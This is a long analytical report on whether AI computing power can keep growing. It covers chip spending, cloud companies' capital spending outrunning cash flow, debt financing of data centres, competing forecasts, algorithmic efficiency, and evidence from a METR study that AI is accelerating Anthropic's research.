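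The yearly figures behind the 49% average vary widely. Epoch's quarterly estimates add up to about $39 billion of spending on AI chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, all in 2025 dollars. Spending grew 3.1x in 2024 but only 1.6x in 2025. Chips bought in 2024 provided 23% more computing power per dollar than those bought in 2023, and the gain in 2025 was 91% because buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The computing power bought in a year grew about 3.8x in 2024 and 3.1x in 2025, so Blackwell made up for much of the slowdown in spending. A late or disappointing chip generation would instead slow the growth of computing power.

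The 91% is also partly due to the metric, because Epoch AI measures bits processed per second, which reflects the GB300's fast 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch found that newly installed compute grew 2.7x in 2025 when measured in H100-equivalents, which are based on 8-bit speed. Dividing that by the 1.6x growth in spending implies that price-performance improved about 1.7x that year.

Companies can also get more for their money by designing their own chips. Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's newer GB300 delivers 2.3 times as much. But Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and Nvidia's at a sale price that includes Nvidia's large profit margin. Avoiding that margin improves performance per dollar only once. Google is now doing this on a large scale. Its partner Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing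 power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second quarter, according to Epoch.

### Spending has outgrown cash flow

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so its growth depends heavily on their budgets. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the capital spending of the first four at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is 84% more than a year earlier and equal to 84% of their spending in all of 2024, which implies they spent about $250 billion that year. The four expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, so their spending is growing 1.7x a year since 2024. Computing power needs that rate of spending growth to increase 2.5x a year, although some of the money goes to buildings, power equipment and projects unrelated to AI.

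Analysts underestimated the growth in spending. Their consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the five companies' capital spending was growing 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests, was growing 23% a year. Epoch projected that spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

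Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta together spent $45 billion more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. A year earlier they had $36 billion left over. Microsoft still had $19 billion left over, so the four companies together were about $27 billion short.

Epoch projected that Alphabet would reach this point in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but both reached it sooner. Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company (The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*). Meta's turned negative one quarter later.

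If spending equalled cash flow in late 2026 and both trends continued, spending would be 1.9 times cash flow two years later. The companies would then have to raise nearly half of what they spend from outside sources. They have already begun raising outside money. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the five companies issued $218 billion in bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending in 2027 will reach up to $1,163 billion and exceed cash flow by about $163 billion.

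All five companies remain profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its life. A company that writes off its equipment evenly over five years and increases its spending 1.7x each year deducts only about 45% of the latest year's spending from that year's profit. If spending stopped growing, the yearly deduction would rise to 100% of annual spending within four years. Profits could therefore keep shrinking for years after spending levelled off, unless AI brought in much more revenue.

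Investors have begun to react to the spending. Alphabet's shares fell 13% after its third-quarter results, and the four largest spenders lost a combined total of nearly $900 billion in market value. Alphabet still plans to spend significantly more in 2027. 聯合新聞網 reports that it has promised suppliers $924 billion in future purchases, more than four times its capital spending for 2026. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, plans to increase its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027. But Oracle expects its spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, when it wants to pay for growth without outside money.

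### Can AI revenue pay for it?

Lenders and shareholders will keep supplying money only if they expect AI to earn it back. So far, revenue has grown faster than spending. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, add up the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year:

| Date | Combined annualised revenue | Growth rate over the following period, per year |
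|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | 3.1x |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 4.7x |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 7.5x |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | |

The total is somewhat inflated because Anthropic books the full price when customers buy access through a cloud company, while OpenAI books only its own share. Growth may also have slowed within 2026, since the two companies' revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have caused a one-time surge, as ChatGPT did in 2023. They also note that if AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of the world economy in about six years, so growth must slow unless AI transforms the economy.

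According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. If everything in it lasted five years, it would cost $8.5 billion a year in total. A year of spending at the 2026 level, $730 billion, would buy about 19 GW at that price. By a rough calculation, those data centres would have to bring in more than $160 billion a year for five years to cover these costs, before interest and salaries. You and Bye cite an estimate that the entire generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, so covering the costs of one year's spending would take most of the market's current revenue.

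The calculation is too harsh in some respects, because buildings last longer than five years and the chips are also used to rank posts, place advertisements and serve ordinary cloud customers. Much also depends on growth. If the market triples within a year, it can cover 2026's spending several times over, but the next trillion dollars of spending will be hard to justify if growth stalls.

### Borrowing against future revenue

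AI developers have much less cash than the cloud companies, but they can borrow against income they haven't yet earned. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind a set of data centres for Anthropic. Anthropic announced the project in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders committed much of the money before its revenue surged in 2026.

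In the largest deal, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created solely for the deal. The company buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment, and it then covers any remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. The other $4.5 billion has no such guarantee, is repaid last, and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion of $24 billion. At 8.5%, interest on that $24 billion would be $660 million a year higher, though part of the difference in rates reflects the order of repayment rather than the guarantee.

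Google plays a similar role for $15.2 billion of loans that pay for 1.43 GW of data-centre capacity at five sites.

Epoch concludes from this that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier developers' growth. The deals show that investors will pay for computing power well ahead of proven revenue. But Broadcom and Google are guaranteeing the payments of a customer whose orders bring them business. If demand for AI fell sharply, they would lose sales and owe money on the guarantees at the same time.

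The next deals will also be harder to finance. Broadcom and its lending partners want to support more than 20 GW for frontier developers by 2028. At the first deal's price per gigawatt, that would take up to about $700 billion, over three times what the five big cloud companies raised from bonds in nine months.

### Growing by taking a larger share

A developer's current share of the world's computing power limits how long it can grow faster than the world total. Suppose a developer has 10% of that total and grows 5x a year, while the total grows 2.5x. Its share would reach 20% after one year, 40% after two and 80% after three. In the fourth year it could grow at most 3.1x, even if it took every remaining chip, and after that at most 2.5x a year.

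The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. The last column uses Epoch's higher estimate of the chips in operation at the time, 16 million H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Computing power used, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world computing power in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
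| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.1 million | | 38% |

With the lower estimate of 12 million, the five developers' share rises to about half. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because Google and Meta also use chips for advertising and recommendations, and Google uses them for cloud customers too.

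OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute is still growing faster than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI expects its data-centre capacity to rise from 1.9 GW in 2025 to a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its power capacity would grow 2.5x a year and its computing power about 3.5x. Demand from the two companies probably contributed to a rise of about 30% in GPU rental prices during early 2026.

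If all five developers increased their computing power 4x a year while the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.6x, they would need every AI chip in the world by early 2028. They would have to slow down before then, since other companies won't give up all their chips. Further growth would have to come from higher chip production. For the whole industry to keep increasing its computing power 4x a year, its spending would have to grow 2.7x a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, or nearly 1% of the world economy, spending would reach about $20 trillion in 2030. Even at 1.7x a year, it would reach about $4.9 trillion, or roughly 4%.

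Epoch AI considers the faster path feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. But it doesn't expect progress to stop when the developers run out of chips to take over. Even with constant spending, developers would add chips every year, the chips would improve, and researchers could train new models on a fixed amount of computing power.

### Larger projects take longer

Time may slow growth as well as money. In an essay from 2025, Epoch AI argued that investors won't spend a thousand times more in one step, because a mistake would cost too much. They prefer to scale up in stages, wait for each new model to reach customers, and then decide whether to continue. Each stage takes longer than the one before, because larger investments run into slower constraints:

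| A developer's investment in compute | Main constraint | Time from planning to use |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting GPUs | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying GPUs | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
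| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch's best guess was that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. At the time, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. If that growth continued, the total would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

A simple version of the argument, in which each tenfold increase in spending adds a year to the time a step takes, produces almost the same delay. A 2.2x increase is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so each step takes about a third of a year longer than the last. Five steps then take 1.3, 1.7, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.7 years, or about ten years instead of five. Over that time, spending rises from $15 billion to about $770 billion.

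The essay gives several reasons why the effect might be smaller. With better tests, investors could judge what a model is worth before customers have used it. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, or build unusually fast, as xAI did with its first Colossus site. Epoch is also inconsistent about the size of the effect. Its main estimate is a year for every tenfold increase, but a later passage contrasts four months with eight.

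Data centres haven't slowed growth as the essay predicted. Its forecast date for Meta's Hyperion site was late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch now expects the site in January 2028. OpenAI's compute spending is growing 3x a year, faster than the 2.2x used in the essay's forecast, and some investors have lent money for Anthropic's data centres without waiting for results. The argument looks stronger for chip factories, since most of those that companies decide to build now will open in 2029 or later. Smaller delays also occur. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late.

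### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Projection | Main assumption | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible by 2030 | Power runs short before chips, data or latency | Companies found power faster than Epoch's central estimate, and packaging and memory ran short first |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | Runs of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, on clusters costing about $200 billion | Investment keeps growing, and AI revenue grows 3x a year | Revenue and total computing power have grown faster than projected, but no larger run than Grok 4 is known |
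| Epoch AI, 2025, on lead times | One developer owns $1 trillion of compute around 2035, not 2030 | Each tenfold increase adds a year | Spending has sped up |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Growth at the leading developers slows to the world's rate within a few years | They run out of chips to take from others | Not yet tested, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are still gaining share |

Both forecasts for training runs could come true even if growth slowed considerably. Starting from Grok 4, the largest run would have to grow only about 3.0x a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, or about 2.7x a year to reach 10²⁹ FLOP, compared with a trend of 5x a year since 2020. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run in 2026. At 5x a year, the record would have passed 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. An undisclosed run may be larger, but the lack of a larger public run is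 consistent with a slowdown.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, is more optimistic than its own figures support. It projects that until 2030 training computation will keep growing 4x to 5x a year, while the total capacity of leading AI chips grows 2.3x a year. It also estimates that a frontier run occupies about 2.5% of installed capacity. If runs don't get longer, five years at these rates would raise that share to about 40% if training computation grows 4x a year, and to more than 100% if it grows 5x. The world's stock of chips is growing somewhat faster than Epoch projected, at 2.6x a year, which would lower the shares to about 22% and 66%. The 5x trend therefore looks very unlikely to last until 2030, and even 4x would require using a very large share of the world's leading AI chips for one model.

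Other forecasters expect the slowdown sooner. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, expects appreciable slowing from 2027, and Vladimir Nesov, an independent commentator, expects it after about 2028. The 2026 data can't confirm or rule out either forecast. The cloud companies' negative cash flow in the third quarter suggests financial pressure has begun, but their plans for 2027 don't yet show a slowdown.

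Forecasts for inference depend more on memory than on money. In *The finances of AI*, Epoch estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million AI agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. Bogaart and colleagues at Epoch also estimate that the number of tokens the world could serve is growing 3x to 4x a year while demand grows about 10x, though they caution that the two are hard to compare directly. If demand really is outgrowing supply, high prices for computing power would help finance more of it.

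Money could still limit the very largest run, which would need about 25 to 50 GW at the end of 2030 if the forecasts for chip factories hold. A gigawatt should still cost roughly $38 billion then, because performance per dollar and performance per watt are improving at similar rates. The data centres would therefore cost about $1 trillion to $1.9 trillion, or $210 billion to $425 billion a year if they last five years. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. To reach that annual range by 2030, its budget would have to grow 1.4x to 1.7x a year, not counting chips to serve customers. That is much slower than its present 3x growth, but it would require annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

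## If computing power grows more slowly, does AI progress slow too?

If the forecasts for factories, power and money are right, AI chip sales will grow 1.6x to 2.0x a year for the rest of the decade instead of 2.5x, and the largest training run will grow about 4x a year instead of 5x. AI progress would probably slow by less, because computing power is only one input to a better model and each extra unit of it has brought a smaller gain than the one before.

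### How computing power becomes capability

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI showed that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers add weights, data and computation. Such curves are known as scaling laws. When a developer balances weights and data well, the fit from the Chinchilla study is close to

error = floor + *k* / *C*^0.15

where *C* is the FLOP used in training and *k* is a constant. The floor is the error that no amount of training removes, because text is partly unpredictable.

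With this exponent, ten times as much computation cuts the avoidable error, the part above the floor, by about 29%. If that error starts at 100, successive tenfold increases bring it to 71, 50 and 35. Halving it therefore takes about 100 times the computation, which developers reach in 2.9 years if computation grows 5x a year and in five years if it grows 2.5x a year.

Users care about what a model can do, not its prediction error. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many tests into one scale. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The record score has risen by a fairly steady number of points a year while training computation has multiplied. We would expect this if multiplying computation by a given factor added a similar number of points each time, but other inputs grew over the same years too.

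Developers also improve models by using computing power for experiments to find better methods, and for inference, so that a model can work longer on each question. Reinforcement learning trains reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, to work through many steps before they answer. Longer reasoning can partly replace a larger training run, but the provider pays for it with every question.

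### Effective compute

Better methods let a developer reach the same result with less computation. Researchers combine the two sources of progress as

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method needs half the FLOP for the same result, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. The table shows what happens when growth in physical compute slows. The last column is based on the assumptions that the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute and that 15x annual growth in effective compute produced the 14 points a year seen since late 2024. Growth of 7.5x a year would then add 14 × log 7.5 / log 15, or about 10 points a year.

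| Physical compute, per year | Algorithmic efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Effective compute after five years | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 3x | 15x | 760,000x | 14 |
| 4x | 3x | 12x | 250,000x | 13 |
| 2.5x | 3x | 7.5x | 24,000x | 10 |
| 2.5x | 6x | 15x | 760,000x | 14 |
| 2.5x | 1.87x | 4.7x | 2,200x | 8 |

If growth in computing power slows from 5x to 2.5x a year, developers have 32 times less effective compute after five years, but the index still rises at about three-quarters of its former pace. Five years of progress would then take 6.7 years. If algorithmic efficiency improved 6x a year instead of 3x, that would fully offset the slowdown in computing power. The last row covers the opposite case, in which algorithmic progress depends so heavily on computing power that it slows by the same proportion.

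The 3x figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 5.3x. In December 2025, Ho and another group of colleagues made new estimates using a scale that combined many benchmarks, and got somewhat faster rates that were broadly consistent with the earlier ones. If physical compute grows 2.5x a year, effective compute could grow between 4.5x and 13x a year based on the 2024 interval alone. The uncertainty about algorithms is therefore larger than the difference between the two growth rates for hardware.

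In the same month, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, published a much higher estimate. Scher looked at the models from 2023 to 2025 that used the least computation to match a given level of capability, and found that the requirement fell 16x to 60x a year. Scher calls this catch-up progress, because it measures how little computation developers need to reach a level that somebody else has already reached. Developers who follow can train on a leading model's answers and skip the experiments that failed. A developer at the frontier has nobody to copy, so 60x would be the wrong figure to use in the formula for the largest runs.

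Prices show a similar pattern. The cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 47% a quarter over the past three years, or 13x a year, according to an Epoch AI study summarised by Stewart (2026) in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Chips that deliver 1.49x as much performance per dollar each year would explain only a small part of this fall. The remaining 9x or so must come from smaller models, better software, and perhaps thinner profit margins. Falling prices make old capabilities widely available but affect the frontier only indirectly, by freeing chips for other work.

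### Do better algorithms need more chips?

Slower growth in computing power would slow AI progress directly, and would also slow the discovery of better algorithms if researchers need computing power to find them. Epoch AI takes roughly this view in *AI in 2030*. It argues that the most valuable innovations have been general methods that let developers use more computation, such as the Transformer and running neural networks on GPUs, and that some evidence suggests researchers need growing computing power to develop them. But it calls this a key uncertainty, and accepts that capabilities could improve faster than it predicts if computing power isn't the bottleneck.

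Experiments published by an MIT group in late 2025 support the idea that algorithmic progress is linked to growth in computing power. The group tested well-known improvements in small models and found that they explained only a small part of the efficiency gains estimated by Ho and colleagues. Most of the rest came from the switch from the older LSTM network to the Transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. On this account, part of what looks like algorithmic progress came from scaling up, and smaller increases in scale would bring less of it.

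What matters for experiments may be how many of them a company can afford near the size of its largest models:

number of near-frontier experiments = research compute / compute per experiment

If research compute grows 2.5x a year while the largest models grow 5x, the number of near-frontier experiments researchers can run halves every year. If both grow 2.5x, it stays the same. So a slowdown in the largest runs could leave researchers with more chances to test ideas at realistic scale than the present trend would. Whitfill and Wu's results for raw compute conflict with their results for near-frontier experiments, so they don't settle which one researchers need.

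### The slowdown after 2023

Recent history offers an imperfect test. The computing capacity of newly sold AI chips grew about 6x in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since, but progress in AI capability did not slow with it. Epoch AI finds that the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which split the data at April 2024, found about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after.

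| Record holder | Released | ECI score | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 137 | |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 162 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | 174 | 28 |

Bogaart and colleagues say that Fable 5.2 scored higher than the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted, but stress that this is one data point. Epoch had also changed how it calculates the scores shortly before, which moved those of stronger models by about one point on average. Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159 to 166, and that uncertainty alone means the last rate in the table could be anywhere between 20 and 35.

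Scores have also risen without larger known training runs. GPT-4.5 scored 138 in February 2025. Less than six months later, GPT-5 scored 150, although it probably took less computation to train. Grok 4, whose training run is still the largest known, scored 147 in July 2025, and the record is now 27 points above that.

This doesn't show that capability is independent of chips, partly because new chips take time to affect models. Chips take months to install, a large training run takes months more, and developers then spend time on post-training. The chips that companies bought in the rush of 2023 would mostly have helped models that came out in late 2024 and 2025. Growth in the total stock of chips also slowed much more gently than sales growth did. A slowdown that began in 2024 may only now be affecting new models.

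Slower growth in computing power has had little effect on the leading developers, because they have been taking a larger share of the world's chips. The important test of whether it slows AI progress will come when they can no longer increase their share.

Developers also moved computing power to where it helped most. When reasoning models appeared, reinforcement learning used only a small part of training compute, so developers could increase it much faster than their total. If reinforcement learning compute starts at 1% of the total and grows 10x a year while the total grows 2.5x, its share quadruples each year and reaches half after 2.8 years. From then on, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as the total.

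The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted such a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks the model completes half the time. The post estimated that time horizons were growing about 10x a year, up from an earlier estimate of 3.3x, and predicted that growth would slow again once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of compute spending. The ECI shows no such slowdown so far, but the forecast also covers 2027, which has not started.

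### What the index leaves out

The index may overstate recent progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, including the ECI, the best fit was a pair of straight lines. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

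The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems with only five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best, which suggests no acceleration. A change of pace would be hard to detect, because WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. But the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning therefore works best, so progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check.

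A single overall score also hides uneven skills. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that Anthropic's models are stronger at software and weaker at mathematics than other models with the same overall score, although the mathematics gap was within one point for two recent models. The scale also has no natural unit. A ten-point gain means that a model answers more and harder questions, but it may not be worth as much to users at 170 as at 130.

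### Three loops, and the slowest one

Slower hardware growth would matter less if AI could speed up hardware progress. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three ways AI can feed back into its own progress: through software, chip technology and chip production. They differ most in how long they take to produce gains. The times below are based on how long it takes to design chips and build factories.

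| Loop | What AI improves | What has to happen before the gain arrives | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data, kernels | Researchers test the change and use it on existing chips | Days to months |
| Chip technology | The design of chips | Existing factories make the new chip and customers install it | Two to three years |
| Chip production | Factories, equipment and power supply | Companies build and equip new plants | Two to five years |

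AI can already help with kernels and chip design, which engineers can check in simulation. Even if an agent could design a chip in a week instead of a year, a factory would still need time to make it. Production is the slowest step because much of the work is physical. Builders put up the plant, suppliers deliver thousands of machines, and ASML's suppliers have to expand before it can ship more lithography systems. AI could improve the planning, but it would need capable robots to replace most of the people who do this work.

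AI can also help production by earning money. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that more revenue pays for more compute, but leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing about 10x a year once it accounts for most of the revenue among leading AI companies. As long as memory and lithography machines are sold out, much of the extra money raises their prices, and output increases only years later.

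In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) build an economic model with two feedback loops. Better technology in one research sector helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. But new ideas also get harder to find, so growth becomes explosive only if the two loops together are stronger than these diminishing returns. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and just 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity (infinite modelled growth) within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

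Full automation of software research is a demanding condition. InnovationEval tests whether frontier models can automate AI research, and Stewart reports that Epoch's answer in October 2026 was "not yet". OpenAI's agents completed only a quarter of tasks on inference and serving code without help.

Toby Ord is more sceptical of the mathematics. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026), he argues that singular growth is harder to reach than recent models inspired by economics suggest. Growth can become singular only if the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the loop, rapidly approaches zero.

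Suppose each trip round the loop doubles AI's ability to do research, and the first takes 12 months. If every trip takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 24 months. If the trips take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, and so on, growth is still faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. If no trip can take less than a month, growth eventually becomes exponential, at twelve doublings a year. If every trip requires a new chip factory, each takes at least about two years. So any explosive phase would have to come, at least at first, from software running on existing chips.

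*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists at METR and elsewhere, studies the same feedback using a series of simple models of how AI may speed up AI research. Two of the economists say in a METR note (2026) that different definitions of recursive self-improvement have caused much confusion. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, for example, uses the term for a system that designs its successor with no human involvement. Under a looser definition, in which AI helps its developers work faster, the process has already begun.

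### The evidence from Anthropic

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with him.

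The gain from coding agents depends heavily on how much of their code is useful. Suppose coding accounts for 40% of research output and combines with the other work as a weighted product. Eight times as much code then raises output by a factor of 8^0.4, or 2.3x. But if agents write three lines where a person would have written one, useful code grows only 2.7x and output only 1.5x. Doubling researchers' output also doesn't double the pace of progress, because they still compete for the same chips to run their experiments.

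Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR then studied Anthropic using internal training-compute figures, scores for unreleased models, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Its researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, progress since October 2025 was 1.9x the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x.

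METR said it was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2x its old pace without AI's help. METR found that the gains came mainly from researchers using AI as an assistant, and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

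If effective compute had been growing 15x a year, doubling that pace would mean 225x a year. With physical compute still growing 5x, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 45x a year, far above Ho and colleagues' interval. Either efficiency is now improving at a rate otherwise seen only in catch-up, or each increase in effective compute now raises the index by more points, perhaps because developers train heavily on the kinds of task it contains. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, making the present look fast.

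Much also depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that public models alone fit an unchanged trend with a single step up at Claude Mythos. Adding unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7x, in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, to 1.9x. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

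Anthropic employees' estimates were far higher than METR's. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says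 it is hard to tell by how much. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

The most relevant finding for a world with fewer new chips is that METR saw no significant bottleneck in training compute, experiment compute, data or algorithms over the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in this, because it changed its mind several times during the investigation. The finding is also about Anthropic, whose compute spending has been growing about 4x a year. It shows that progress can speed up without faster growth in computing power, but not that progress can keep its pace when that growth slows. If all of Anthropic's acceleration came from algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency kept improving 45x a year, halving the growth rate of physical compute to 2.5x a year would still leave progress at 1.7 times its old pace. If researchers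 need growing compute to find those improvements, progress would be slower than that, and memory and chip factories would limit software too.
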